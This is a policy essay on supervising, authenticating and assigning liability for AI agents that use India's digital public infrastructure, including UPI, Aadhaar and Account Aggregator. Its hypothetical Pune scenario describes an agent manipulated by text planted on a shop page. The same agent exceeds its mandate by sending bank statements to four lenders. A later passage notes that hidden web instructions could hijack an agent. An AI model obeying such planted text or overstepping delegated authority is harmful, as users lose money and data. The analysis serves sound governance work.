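# Governing AI agents on national digital public infrastructure: the case of India

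## India's digital public infrastructure and the arrival of AI agents

Digital public infrastructure (DPI) consists of shared national digital systems on which governments and companies build services. India's main systems are Aadhaar for identity, DigiLocker for documents, the Unified Payments Interface (UPI) for payments, Account Aggregator for financial data and the Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission (ABDM) for health records. All of them developed around people who read a phone screen and approve each step. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Agents are now beginning to act on these systems, and Indian law and the operators' rules need to specify who supervises the agents, whose consent they act on and who pays for their mistakes.

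### The five systems

*Decoding Digital Public Infrastructure* (Srinivasan, Sharma and Sarma, 2025) takes its definition of digital public infrastructure (DPI) from India's G20 task force on the subject. The task force defines DPI as a set of shared digital systems that are secure and interoperable (software from different organisations can work together on them). These systems follow open standards and give equitable access to public and private services "at societal scale". They also operate under "enabling rules", so the infrastructure includes rules as well as software.

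Srinivasan and colleagues also repeat a common metaphor in which the government lays the track, shared software components are the signals, and the apps people use are the trains. A single system is therefore called a "rail", meaning the channel along which an instruction, a payment or a record travels. Many of the apps belong to private companies. Two of them, PhonePe and Google Pay, handle over 80% of UPI transactions, according to Policy Circle's *Digital public infrastructure*, a 2026 opinion article. An agent will often reach a public rail through a private company's software.

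India has digital public infrastructure (DPI) for identity, payments and data exchange, the three common types named in *Interactions Between Artificial Intelligence and Digital Public Infrastructure* (Nagar and Eaves, 2024).

Aadhaar, the identity system, gives each resident a number tied to fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph. To verify someone's identity, a bank or ministry sends the number and, say, a fingerprint to the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which confirms or denies the match. Aadhaar dates from 2009, according to IBEF's *Digital India*, and by July 2026 the government had issued over 1.44 billion numbers, according to its magazine New India Samachar (2026). In September 2026, UIDAI's chairman said the agency handled about 100 million authentications a day from more than 600 organisations and was preparing for 250 to 300 million, according to Business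 Standard's *Aadhaar prepares to scale authentications to 300 million a day* (2026).

DigiLocker, which IBEF dates to 2015, is a digital wallet for official documents such as driving licences and school certificates. By 31 July 2026 it had over 720 million registered users and more than 9.3 billion issued documents, according to the government's Press Information Bureau (PIB).

UPI moves money between bank accounts in seconds through a phone app. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) owns and operates it. NPCI says UPI began as a pilot with 21 banks on 11 April 2016, and that banks began putting their apps on Google's store on 25 August that year. In a 2026 release, the Ministry of Electronics & IT reported more than 554 million individual users, 65 million merchants and 731 banks.

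In November 2026 UPI carried 24.72 billion payments worth ₹31.13 trillion, up 21% in number and 18% in value from a year earlier, according to IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026). October's total was higher, at 25.47 billion, but October has one more day. November's daily average of 824 million was a record, and the average payment was only ₹1,259, according to figures in Free Press Journal's *UPI Hits Record 824 Million Daily Transactions In November*. In the first half of 2026 UPI accounted for 86.7% of India's payments by number but only 9.6% by value, according to a Reserve Bank of India (RBI, the central bank) report summarised in IANS's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes* (2026). Because UPI handles so many small, frequent purchases, it is an obvious place to try out agents, but their mistakes could add up without any single one looking serious.

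The other two systems carry records. Under Account Aggregator, RBI-licensed companies fetch a customer's financial data, such as bank statements, from the institution that holds it and deliver it to one the customer has approved, often a lender. The customer's approval is recorded in a consent artefact, a machine-readable record of what data may go to whom, for what purpose and for how long. ABDM gives a person a health account and links records from hospitals, clinics and laboratories to it. Ujiyari's *India's Digital Public Infrastructure Crosses 144 Crore Aadhaar Mark* (2026), a study guide for civil-service candidates, dates Account Aggregator to 2021 and ABDM to 27 September 2021. According to News On AIR's *Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission achieves milestone of over 100 crore health records* (2026), ABDM had over one billion linked records by May 2026, twice the number in February 2025,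 and more than 450 public and private software products had connected to it.

### An ordinary UPI payment

Suppose a customer pays a grocer ₹450. An early edition of NPCI's *Unified Payments Interface Procedural Guidelines* describes how the payment is processed. Its money limits are out of date, but it is still the clearest account of who takes part and in what order messages are sent. Up to four organisations are involved besides NPCI. One bank supports the customer's UPI app (the app's bank) and one holds the customer's account (the issuer bank). These may be different banks, and the same is true for the grocer.

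In the first step, registration, the customer's phone automatically sends an encrypted text message to the app's bank, which ties the phone number to that handset. The customer then sets a PIN by entering the last six digits and expiry date of a debit card and a one-time password that the issuer bank sends by text. From then on, the system treats whoever has the phone, the SIM and the card details as the account holder.

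| Step | What happens | Where the system assumes a human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer opens the app, scans the grocer's QR code or types a UPI address, and enters ₹450. | A person has chosen the payee and the amount. |
| 2 | The app displays the details. The customer types a PIN into a keypad that NPCI supplies and that hides the digits from the app. | A person has read the screen and knows the secret. |
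| 3 | The app's bank checks that the request comes from the registered handset and forwards it to NPCI. | The owner is holding the phone. |
| 4 | NPCI asks the bank behind the grocer's app which account the UPI address stands for. | Nowhere. |
| 5 | NPCI sends a debit request with the encrypted PIN to the issuer bank, which checks the PIN and takes ₹450 from the account. | A correct PIN means that the customer agreed. |
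| 6 | NPCI sends a credit request to the grocer's bank, which adds ₹450 to the grocer's account. | Nowhere. |
| 7 | Confirmations travel back to both apps. | A person will notice an error and complain, usually through the app. |

The payment flow is shorter when the app's bank is also the issuer bank, because that bank can debit the account itself and ask NPCI only for the credit. Oracle's *India Unified Payments Interface-UPI*, a manual for bank software, describes the same arrangement.

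The guidelines call this two-factor authentication. The handset is the first factor, which the app's bank checks, and the PIN is the second, which the issuer bank checks. They also allow a fingerprint or iris scan, matched by UIDAI, in place of the PIN. NPCI concludes that the customer "is in complete control of transaction". When the customer uses a PIN, though, no step in the table checks whether a human is making the payment. Software that could operate the phone and had the PIN would produce the same messages as the phone's owner, and the issuer bank could not tell the two apart from those messages alone. As another safeguard, the guidelines say the app's bank and the issuer bank should check how often each customer pays, preferably in real time. This check could flag an agent that is working correctly but splits a shopping list among six shops, and it would miss a faulty agent that buys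 the wrong thing once a week.

### What makes software an agent

A chatbot produces text, and the person who reads it decides what to do. Muni, a chatbot that Nagar and Eaves describe, helps people in 37 Danish municipalities find digital public services. If it gives someone the wrong form, that person can still notice the mistake before sending it.

On UPI, a standing instruction is set up as a mandate, which permits later debits within limits the customer has approved in advance, for example for a monthly subscription. Nobody supervises each debit, but the software makes no decisions because the customer has already fixed the payee and the terms.

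Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish between a model's output, an agent's decision and an agent's action. In a grocery order, the output might be a sentence ranking two brands of rice by price, the decision is to buy the cheaper one, and the action is placing the order and paying for it. A chatbot supplies only the output. With a mandate, a person decides once and the software repeats the action. An agent does all three, and the person sees the result afterwards, if at all.

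These categories are less distinct in practice than their definitions suggest. *When AI takes over the daily UPI payments* (Seth, 2026) gives three examples of commands to an agent. "Pay my electricity bill when it becomes due" is barely more than a mandate. Booking a taxi to the airport if the fare is below ₹600 adds one condition. Restocking "the usual household items" while keeping the weekly groceries under ₹2,000 leaves the shop, brand, quantity and day to the software. Seth's worries all concern this third kind of command. The agent might buy a cheaper product than the usual one or interpret "usual" differently from the user, or an online shop might steer it towards something more expensive. A spending limit caps the damage in these cases but doesn't prevent them.

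It also matters whom the agent works for. A citizen's agent acts on authority the citizen has delegated to it, so the main difficulty is establishing how much. A company's agent, such as one a lender uses to read bank statements and make offers, acts for the company, and the people it deals with may not know it exists. The state's agents raise a harder problem, because people cannot turn to a different government. According to the Ministry of Electronics & IT, India pays cash benefits from 318 schemes into bank accounts through Aadhaar-linked transfers. If an agent decided who qualified for them, a wrong decision could stop the income of a family that had no part in choosing or instructing the agent.

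India's payment and identity operators are now preparing for agents that act on behalf of citizens. Seth cites a Reuters report from about the start of September 2026 that India was working on a framework to let agents make small UPI payments without the user approving each one, under rules and spending limits set beforehand. NPCI already offers UPI Circle, which lets one user give another limited authority to pay, and it plans a standard for agents called the Unified Agent Protocol. On the identity side, UIDAI's chairman expected that in three years people might delegate authentication to agents, as Kanchwala reported in *Instead Of Humans Trying To Authenticate, They May Delegate It To Agents* (2026). At the same session, Jitendra Gupta of the financial technology company Jupiter imagined an agent that checks its user into a hotel and can share an address and a photograph, "nothing else".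 His example was a proposal, and the current systems were built for people to use themselves.

### A user in Pune

A hypothetical user in Pune gives an agent three tasks: buy the household's groceries for under ₹2,000 a week, refill a parent's regular medicines, and find a cheaper loan than the current one. The agent needs UPI to pay for the groceries and medicines. It also needs the parent's prescription, which may be in a hospital's records and available through ABDM. To compare loans properly, it needs bank statements, which it can get through Account Aggregator, and a lender that wants to proceed will ask for proof of identity through Aadhaar or DigiLocker. Together, the three tasks can involve all five systems.

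The agent then buys an expensive brand of cooking oil because the shop's page contains text written to influence software. It reorders a medicine the doctor stopped last month because the hospital's record still lists it. It sends a year of bank statements to four lenders when the user wanted only a table of interest rates.

Several parties might be held responsible for this. The user picked the agent and worded the errands loosely. The deployer, the company that offers the agent to users, decided which shops and records it could reach and when it had to stop and ask. The developer made the underlying AI model and may know nothing about the user or UPI.

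NPCI publishes a list of duties for the organisations that moved the money. A UPI app company that is not a bank can take part only through a bank, must follow that bank's and NPCI's requirements, and must give customers a way to complain. The app's bank must make sure that the app is secure and that auditors have examined it. NPCI approves the participants and writes the rules, including those on their liabilities. The issuer bank debited the account, and the merchant's bank received the money. NPCI's list has no entry for an agent or for the company that deploys one.

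The remaining parties are the merchant, which wrote the page that misled the agent, and the hospital, which kept the outdated record. The loan errand also involves the lenders and the account aggregator. It is not obvious that a single party was at fault in any of the three mishaps. With the tablet, the hospital failed to update a record, the deployer let the agent reorder medicine without asking, and the user never looked at the order.

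This raises three questions. The first is who supervises the Pune agent and who can switch it off. RBI and NPCI oversee payments, UIDAI oversees identity, and the National Health Authority oversees health data, but nobody regulates the points where these systems meet, as Policy Circle complains. The Pune agent operates at those points.

India's payment and data-sharing systems accept particular forms of consent: a PIN for a payment, a mandate for a series of payments, and a consent artefact for a transfer of financial data. An instruction to an agent such as "Find me a cheaper loan" is none of these, so someone must decide whether it can authorise every approval the agent later gives in the user's name, and how much the user must be told first.

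Liability is the issue users will notice first. If a PIN is stolen, the thief is to blame. But when an agent buys the wrong oil, the payment comes from the right handset and is within the limit, and each bank has followed the rules. The user has still lost money, and somebody has to bear the loss.

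## Deciding who supervises an agent

No Indian authority licenses AI agents as such. Existing supervisors can act against an agent's deployer if the deployer also does something they already regulate, such as handling personal data. It is harder for them to act against a company that only supplies the agent and leaves the user to connect it to everything else.

### Payments

The Payment and Settlement Systems Act 2007 gives RBI its authority over UPI. Nobody may operate a payment system without RBI's authorisation. RBI can inspect an operator, demand its records, give it binding directions and revoke its authorisation. It can impose fines of up to ₹10 lakh or twice the amount involved, whichever is higher. A six-member Payments Regulatory Board has exercised these powers since May 2025. RBI's governor chairs the board, and three of its members are government nominees. Banking law separately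 lets RBI restrict what a bank does.

Who supervises an agent depends largely on what counts as operating a payment system. When a petitioner complained to the Delhi High Court that Google Pay had no authorisation, RBI answered in 2020 that Google Pay only provides an app and does not operate a payment system. The court agreed in 2023. A company whose agent only sends payment instructions to a UPI app does even less than Google Pay, so by the same reasoning it would not need authorisation either.

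RBI can still affect an app through its bank. In January 2024 it ordered Paytm Payments Bank to stop taking deposits. The Paytm app relied on that bank for UPI, so it had to find other banks and get NPCI's approval within weeks. An agent tied to one bank would be vulnerable in the same way, but an agent that works through the user's existing apps doesn't depend on any particular bank.

NPCI is a not-for-profit company that RBI and the Indian Banks' Association set up in 2008. Banks and other regulated payment firms own its shares. It is not a statutory regulator, but its circulars bind banks and apps because they accept its rules when they join UPI. Major changes, including the planned Unified Agent Protocol, need RBI's clearance.

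NPCI's main sanction is to suspend or remove a participant, which is difficult when the participant is large. In 2020 it set a limit of 30% on any app's share of UPI payments, but in December 2024 it gave the apps above that limit until the end of 2026 to comply. PhonePe and Google Pay still dominate UPI, so if one of them offered an agent with a serious fault, NPCI could hardly remove the whole app.

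### Identity, data, health and security

| Supervisor | Source of its power | What it can do | Reach over a company that only supplies an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBI | Payment and Settlement Systems Act 2007; banking law | License, inspect, direct, fine, revoke | Only through a bank or other regulated firm |
| NPCI | RBI's authorisation; agreements with participants | Admit, audit, suspend or remove participants | Only if the company joins UPI |
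| UIDAI | Aadhaar Act 2016 | Approve and audit organisations that check identities, seek penalties of up to ₹1 crore, cut off access | Only if the company itself checks identities through Aadhaar |
| Data Protection Board | Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 | Investigate, order remedies, fine up to ₹250 crore | Yes, if the company decides why and how personal data are processed |
| National Health Authority (NHA) | Government decision; ABDM's policies and agreements | Admit software to ABDM or withdraw its access | Only if the software connects to ABDM |
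| IT ministry | Information Technology Act 2000 | Set duties for online intermediaries; block services on grounds such as national security | Yes, but on narrow grounds |
| CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency | The same Act | Demand information and give security directions, which it is an offence to disobey | Yes, on cybersecurity only |

The Data Protection Board has the best claim to supervise an agent's deployer, because an agent can hardly shop or borrow for someone without using personal data. The data protection act also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in India. But the Board can act only on breaches of data duties, and an agent can buy the wrong cooking oil while handling personal data correctly.

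The Board is also new. When the government began bringing the data protection act into force in November 2025, it delayed most of the Board's powers to investigate and fine by eighteen months. The Board's independence is another concern, since the central government appoints its members. *India's AI Policy Landscape* (2026), an academic critique, notes, however, that the act requires the Board to function independently and that an existing telecom tribunal hears appeals against its orders.

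NHA has the weakest legal position, because the government created it by executive decision and no statute lets it fine anyone. The IT ministry has a statute, but that statute doesn't give it the power to license AI products. In March 2024 the ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get permission before offering under-tested AI models, but dropped that requirement two weeks later.

### Who could act on the Pune agent

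When the Pune agent sent bank statements to four lenders, the transfer concerned two supervisors. RBI licenses the account aggregator that carried the statements, and Account Aggregator delivers data only to firms that a financial regulator supervises. The statements are also personal data, so once the Data Protection Board's powers begin, it could investigate the same transfer and question the deployer as well as the lenders. The data protection act prevails over any law it conflicts with, but RBI and the Board would still have to work out which of them investigates first, and whether one could penalise a lender that has satisfied the other.

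In the case of the discontinued medicine, NHA could withdraw the agent's access to ABDM or take up the outdated record with the hospital. The Board could ask whether the hospital had met its duty to keep data accurate. Drug regulators oversee the pharmacy. None of them is responsible for deciding whether software may reorder a prescription medicine without asking a person.

Regulators have even less basis to act in the case of the expensive cooking oil. The bank debited the right account on a valid instruction, so RBI and NPCI have no breach to pursue. India's consumer protection authority might pursue the shop, since its 2023 guidelines prohibit "dark patterns", designs that trick users into doing something they did not intend. But it is unsettled whether text that only software reads can trick a *user*. Consumer law also covers the deployer, as a seller of services, but a consumer court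 acts on a complaint after the loss. No body in the table would have examined the agent beforehand.

If the same agent makes these mistakes for a hundred thousand users, in practice only the deployer can switch it off everywhere. NPCI could refuse the agent's payments, if it could distinguish them from payments the users made themselves. NHA could disconnect the agent from health records, but the agent could still make purchases. The IT ministry could block the whole service on national security grounds, but overpriced oil would not meet that test.

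### The government's guidelines

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which the IT ministry published in November 2025, set out the government's general position on AI. The drafting committee chose to have existing sector regulators govern the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. It saw no need for a separate AI law at that stage and advised regulators to avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless they were necessary.

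The committee took its seven principles from an earlier RBI committee: trust, people first, innovation over restraint, fairness and equity, accountability, systems understandable by design, and a combined principle of safety, resilience and sustainability. Most are hard to disagree with, except innovation over restraint, under which, other things being equal, "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint". A regulator unsure whether to let an agent reorder medicines could read that as advice to allow it, although under the people-first principle humans should keep final control as far as possible.

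Compliance beyond existing law would be voluntary at first. Companies would adopt codes and standards, certify themselves and publish reports on risks. In return they might get official certificates, technical help or access to a sandbox, which is a supervised trial under relaxed rules. The committee expected regulators to make some of these measures compulsory as the industry matured.

Ravindran and colleagues proposed grading a company's liability by its function, the level of risk and how much care it took, but they left the grades for later. They also wanted to amend the Information Technology Act, whose category of "intermediary" includes telecom companies, search engines and even cyber cafes. An intermediary is immune from liability for other people's unlawful content if it does not start the transmission, choose the recipient or change the data. An agent that picks a shop and sends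 it an order does the first two, so its deployer would struggle to claim that immunity.

The committee mentioned agents mainly as a future problem that "may require us to rethink our current approaches to governance". It recommended audit trails and human approval at critical points. The committee suggested automatic cut-offs instead where software acts too fast for a person to follow, as in high-speed trading.

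In the guidelines, digital public infrastructure is both a cheap way to bring AI services to a large population and a means of enforcement, because engineers can build legal requirements into the systems themselves. For instance, UPI could reject any payment above an agent's limit, so inspectors would not have to look for breaches afterwards. This approach suits agents well, but it makes the operators of these systems very important. The committee's illustrative list of institutions includes RBI, NHA and CERT-In but omits two such operators, NPCI and UIDAI.

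### The bodies set up since

The guidelines called for an AI Governance Group to coordinate policy across government. The Principal Scientific Adviser would chair it, and its members would include ministries and regulators, including the RBI and the Data Protection Board.

The government instead set up the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) on 13 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology established AI Governance and Economic Group*. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, chairs it, and its members come from within the government, according to the official statement in The Manufacturing Frontier's *Government Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group*. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* pointed out that RBI, the Data Protection Board and the telecom, competition and securities regulators are not members. So if RBI and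 the Board disagreed about the Pune lenders, AIGEG would discuss the matter without either of them.

AIGEG's mandate is also wider than supervision. It is to study AI's effects on jobs, draw up a ten-year plan for using AI, and sort uses into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". That sorting could be important for agents. If AIGEG put medicine orders under "pilot", for example, NHA and the drug regulators would have a common starting point, although they would still have to enforce the decision with their own powers.

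The guidelines' other new body, the Technology and Policy Expert Committee, has also existed since April 2026. According to Tech Observer, it brings together academics and industry representatives and can only advise, while AIGEG and the ministries decide. The AI Safety Institute, which predates the guidelines, does research, testing and advisory work. The guidelines left enforcement with the sector regulators. The IT ministry's public activity on agents includes a roundtable at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, where industry and legal experts discussed safety and accountability, according to Digital India's *Trust, Safety and Governance Take Centre Stage at Agentic AI Roundtable* (2026).

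### RBI's own AI framework

The seven principles came from the RBI's Committee on the Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of AI (FREE-AI). Its August 2025 report made 26 recommendations for the financial sector, including a board-approved AI policy at each institution, a sandbox and AI incident reporting.

It also proposed that RBI be "tolerant" of "first time/one-off aberrations". Ravindran and colleagues, who quote this proposal, accepted that AI can cause harm despite reasonable precautions, but added that the rule of law is paramount. For agents, it is hard to decide what counts as a one-off. If a bank's agent misreads the same shop page for ten thousand customers in one afternoon, a single mistake has lost money for ten thousand people.

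The report is not binding. In January 2026 RBI Deputy Governor Shirish Chandra Murmu said it still had to become "appropriate regulation", with regulated firms accountable for the technology they use (Murmu (2026), in *Regulation in the Digital Era*). By August the RBI had draft guidelines on model risk, the risk that a bank relies on a faulty model. Governor Sanjay Malhotra was also urging banks to list every AI system they use, including those inside vendors' products, test each system before use, and keep meaningful human oversight wherever an error could cause material harm (Malhotra (2026), in *Winning in the AI Era*).

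RBI's 2023 directions on outsourcing already require banks' contracts with technology suppliers to give RBI access to relevant records. For AI, Malhotra wants those contracts to also include a right to audit, a right to an explanation and a way to replace the vendor. The principle, as another deputy governor, Swaminathan J, said in April, is that a bank "cannot outsource responsibility to an algorithm, a vendor or a platform" (Swaminathan (2026), in *AI in finance*).

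RBI's framework makes a bank answer for its own AI. This works if the bank offers the agent, because RBI can question the bank and the bank can question its supplier. The framework is much less useful when the customer chooses the agent. It doesn't work for the Pune agent because the user's bank has no contract with the deployer, so it has nothing to audit and may not know that the agent exists.

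### Is the oversight too fragmented?

Murmu described the problem from a regulator's perspective. Companies now split a financial service into parts and deliver it through a mix of regulated and unregulated firms. Several authorities oversee the parts, with "no single authority having a comprehensive, end-to-end view". Each authority may act sensibly within its mandate, but together they may still miss a risk that spans those mandates. Murmu was speaking about digital finance in general, but his description closely fits the Pune agent.

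*India's AI Policy Landscape* makes a similar complaint about security. CERT-In receives reports of cyber incidents, another agency protects critical infrastructure, and the AI Safety Institute studies AI risks, but no statute connects their work. The paper adds that many public bodies lack the expertise to audit AI systems, and that state and local authorities are further behind than the financial regulators. Its evidence comes from laws and policy documents rather than cases in which coordination failed, so it is more useful for identifying where failures could happen than for estimating how often they do.

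Neither source calls for a single AI regulator. The academic paper praises India for relying on sector regulators, because AI does different kinds of harm in different fields. This is a good argument, since a supervisor needs to understand payments to decide whether a bank properly authorised a debit, and medicine to decide whether a hospital record is safe to act on. A new AI authority would have to hire that expertise or borrow it from the RBI and the NHA.

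Malhotra defends the related choice of setting principles and adjusting their demands to each firm's size and risk. A large bank that builds its own models does not need the same rules as a small bank that buys a finished product. Detailed rules also go out of date quickly in this field. Murmu agrees that they do, but warns that firms can interpret principles differently unless supervisors stay closely involved.

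Malhotra's argument is convincing for banks, but it concerns how strictly to regulate firms that RBI already supervises. RBI does not supervise the company that deployed the Pune agent, so even excellent principles for every bank in India would change nothing for that company. The charge of fragmentation is therefore weaker for the individual systems, each of which has an operator or regulator with real powers, and much stronger for the company whose software moves between them.

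Better coordination would help with the overlaps. Murmu points to the Financial Stability and Development Council, where India's financial regulators already meet, but UIDAI and NHA are not members. Joint meetings would also not close the gap around the deployer, since they would give regulators no new powers over it.

Closing that gap requires a legal change, and there are a few options. Murmu cites the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, under which European authorities directly oversee technology suppliers that many financial firms depend on. An Indian version would cover a model developer that serves dozens of banks, but would probably miss an agent that customers choose themselves. NPCI could require every agent on UPI to register, which would bring deployers under its rules for payments but would not cover health records or identity.

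A general AI law could reach further. In April 2026 officials expected AIGEG to push for a single legal framework covering every company that offers AI tools in India (Aryan, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, 2026). On 23 October Vaishnaw said that AI's risks had become serious enough for India to need a law (Hindustan Times, *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law*, 2026). This reversed the position in the guidelines less than a year after they came out. Vaishnaw had promised on 8 October to publish a consultation paper within a month, but it had not appeared by 6 December, a delay the ministry attributed to developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026).

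## Identifying the agent and the person it acts for

When the Pune agent pays for the expensive cooking oil, the bank has to establish who the user is, which agent is calling, whether the user authorised that agent, and whether this purchase is within the authority the user gave. Aadhaar and UPI mainly establish the user's identity, and banks infer the rest.

That inference can fail with an agent. In the cooking oil case, the user is genuine and chose the agent, and the agent had permission to buy groceries. Only the particular purchase is in doubt. The medicine order is more complicated because the user is not the patient, so the pharmacy has to identify two people as well as the software.

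### What Aadhaar authentication proves

Under the *Aadhaar Act 2016*, amended in 2019, an organisation can send UIDAI details such as a name and date of birth instead of biometrics. UIDAI may share some identity information in reply, but it never releases fingerprints or iris scans.

How much a match proves depends on what the bank sent. A live fingerprint or face is good evidence that the person was present, while a matching name and date of birth shows only that the sender knew those details. UIDAI's regulations also allow a one-time password sent to the person's registered phone, and software that can read the phone's messages can enter that password as easily as the person can.

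Even a live fingerprint does not show what the person wanted to do next, or whether an agent was involved. The act defines an authentication record as the time, the identity of the requesting organisation, and UIDAI's response. If an agent had started the process, the record would still name only the bank.

UIDAI may let an organisation authenticate people only if the organisation meets privacy and security standards. In addition, either another law must permit the organisation to offer authentication, or the central government must have approved the purpose as in the interest of the state. In January 2025 the government opened the second option to private companies, for purposes such as making residents' lives easier. An agent's deployer could therefore apply, but it would need approval for its particular purpose.

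The organisation must also get the person's consent and explain what information it may receive, how it will use that information and what the alternatives are. If authentication is voluntary, the organisation cannot refuse service to someone who declines it. But Parliament can make authentication compulsory, and governments can require it for subsidies. Burt (2026) reported in *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India’s digital ID mandatory* that subsidised cooking gas refills would require a biometric check from 1 October 2026. An agent could order the refill, but a person would still have to complete the biometric check.

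Software cannot have its own Aadhaar number. Under the Aadhaar Act, only individuals can get one, not companies. They must submit biometrics and normally must have lived in India for at least 182 of the previous 365 days. The act lets one person consent for another only when a parent or guardian acts for a child. It has no similar provision for an adult who wants a relative, let alone a program, to authenticate in their place.

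This makes it unclear what UIDAI's chairman meant when, as Kanchwala reported, he expected people to delegate authentication to agents. If the agent is to authenticate without a person involved, the act probably has to change. More modestly, the agent could prepare the request and the user could complete it. UIDAI's recent tools suit this version. *UIDAI expands Aadhaar face authentication with native SDK, developer sandbox* (Macdonald, 2026) described a software kit that lets people complete Aadhaar authentication without leaving another company's app. Someone using a shopping agent would not have to switch apps, but would still have to look into the camera.

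### Offline verification and DigiLocker

An organisation can also check someone's identity through offline verification, which means examining a document UIDAI signed earlier instead of querying UIDAI's database. UIDAI's *Aadhaar (Authentication and Offline Verification) Amendment Regulations, 2025*, in force since December 2025, added the Aadhaar Verifiable Credential for this purpose. It can contain a name, address, gender, date of birth, photograph and the last four digits of the Aadhaar number. The holder can share all or part of it, and the recipient can use its digital signature to check that UIDAI issued the credential and that nobody has altered it.

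The recipient can add a face check, in which the Aadhaar app compares a live image with the photograph it stores. Organisations must register with UIDAI to receive these credentials through the app, and UIDAI can audit and penalise them. At least 100 joined within three months, according to Digital India's *100 Entities Onboard to use Aadhaar-Based Offline Verification*.

The new credential partly supports the hotel check-in agent that Jitendra Gupta imagined, because the user can now share only part of it. But the amendment describes sharing by the "Aadhaar number holder" and does not mention anyone acting for the holder. Without the face check, the hotel also learns only that UIDAI issued the credential to a certain person, not that this person sent it. The face check gives stronger proof of identity, but the user has to be present for it, so an unattended agent cannot provide that proof.

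A deployer could use the same credential to verify its users at sign-up, which would at least tie each agent to a real person. It could not keep their biometrics to authenticate for them later, because the act forbids organisations that verify offline from collecting or storing Aadhaar numbers or biometrics.

DigiLocker adds proof of facts about the user. Because the documents come from the bodies that issued them, the lender in the Pune case would not have to trust a scan from the agent. According to IIT Madras and CDAC's *SETU* (2026), a proposal discussed below, DigiLocker cannot yet release a single fact from a document or confirm that fact with a yes or no. An agent that needs to show that its user passed an exam may therefore hand over the whole marksheet. Even a genuine marksheet does not show that the agent had permission to present it.

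### RBI's rules on authenticating payments

In September 2025 the Reserve Bank of India (RBI, 2025) issued directions on authentication for digital payments. The directions have applied to every bank and non-bank company in a payment system since 1 April 2026. Most of the industry relied on one-time passwords sent by text, and RBI wanted to make room for other methods.

The directions define authentication as confirming the credentials of "the customer who is originating the payment instruction". A factor is a "credential of the customer", which can be something the user has, knows or is. RBI's examples include a PIN, a card, a fingerprint and a software token (a secret stored in a program).

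Every domestic digital payment needs at least two different authentication factors unless RBI has exempted it. Except when the customer uses a physical card at a terminal, at least one factor must be dynamic, meaning the proof sent with the payment is unique to that payment. A one-time password qualifies, and so does a signature that a phone creates for a single payment. The factors must also be independent, so that stealing one does not weaken the other.

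Under these definitions, a customer originates the payment, so whether an agent's payment complies depends on who originated it. If the agent is only a tool, like the UPI app, the customer still originates the payment, the PIN and handset are still the customer's credentials, and the payment complies. If the agent originates the payment, because it chose the shop, the goods and the moment, there is no originating customer for the bank to confirm. A key issued to the agent in its own name would not count as a factor either, because it is not the customer's credential.

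The directions don't settle whether to treat the agent as a tool. Doing so is closer to current practice, and the reference to software tokens slightly supports it, since a customer's token could sit inside an agent. But this reading follows the wording of the directions at the expense of their purpose, because the two authentication factors would show that someone once set up the agent correctly and very little about the current payment.

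The independence requirement is harder to meet. An agent that knows the PIN and controls the phone holds both factors, so anyone who takes over the agent, for instance with instructions hidden in a web page, gets both. The requirement binds banks and payment companies but not a deployer outside the payment system, and the bank may not know that the customer has shared the PIN.

### Do any of the exemptions cover an agent?

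RBI listed six exemptions from the two-factor rule when it issued the directions, and it can add others.

| Exempt payment | Could an agent's payment fit? |
|---|---|
| Small contactless card payments | Hardly, as these need a card and a terminal |
| Recurring payments under an e-mandate, after the first | Yes, if the customer authenticated the arrangement at the start |
| Certain prepaid instruments, such as gift cards | Possibly, if the user gives the agent a gift card to spend |
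| Electronic road tolls | Only for tolls |
| Small offline payments | Hardly, as payer and payee must be face to face |
| Travel bookings on corporate cards | Yes, if a company's agent books the travel |

The e-mandate exemption would suit an agent that manages a regular order from one grocer, but not one that compares six shops each week and pays a different one each time. A gift card would work at any shop that accepts it, and the user could lose no more than the balance. However, the card identifies neither the user nor the agent.

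The exemption for corporate travel is surprising because its wording seems to cover a company's agent that picks flights and pays with a corporate card, although RBI granted it in 2012 and is very unlikely to have had such software in mind. Tolls are also a precedent, because a tag on the windscreen triggers the payment without anyone's approval. But the tag pays for only one thing, from a known payee at a published price.

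The weekly grocery errand fits none of the six, because the shop, the goods and the amount all vary. The user must either supply two factors each time, which defeats much of the purpose of having an agent, or rely on one of the delegated payment arrangements that NPCI has built or is planning.

The two-factor rule also does not apply to cross-border payments. Since 1 October 2026, card issuers have had to be able to authenticate the customer for one-off online card payments to foreign merchants, but only when the merchant's side requests it. They must also run risk-based checks on all such payments. An agent may still face a weaker test when it buys from a foreign merchant than when it buys from an Indian one.

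If a customer loses money because a payment did not comply with the directions, the issuer bank must compensate the customer in full and "without demur". So a bank that let agents pay with a single factor, outside the exemptions, would bear every resulting loss. The rule does not cover the user in the oil case if the agent entered the right PIN on the right phone, because the bank has complied. Whether other rules protect that user depends largely on whether the payment counts as fraud. On its own, the compensation rule gives a bank a reason to check credentials properly, but not to find out whether an agent is using them.

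### Swaminathan's question

RBI Deputy Governor Swaminathan J raised this problem in a speech that the RBI published on 7 December 2026. According to IANS's *Protect customers in era of agentic AI, RBI Dy Governor urges banks* (2026), he asked how a bank monitoring payments could tell a payment the customer authorised from one in which an agent used the customer's legitimate credentials for something the customer did not intend. He gave the example of a customer who asks an AI assistant to analyse a month's spending, where it is unclear whether the request also allows the assistant to buy something or move money.

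Banks' current monitoring is poorly suited to distinguishing an agent from the customer it acts for. RBI's directions allow an issuer to consider the location, the device, the customer's habits and past payments, and to ask for more proof when something looks wrong. Such checks can catch a thief using a new phone in another city. But an agent on the customer's own phone has the right device and location, and if it learned from past orders, its payments will also match the customer's habits.

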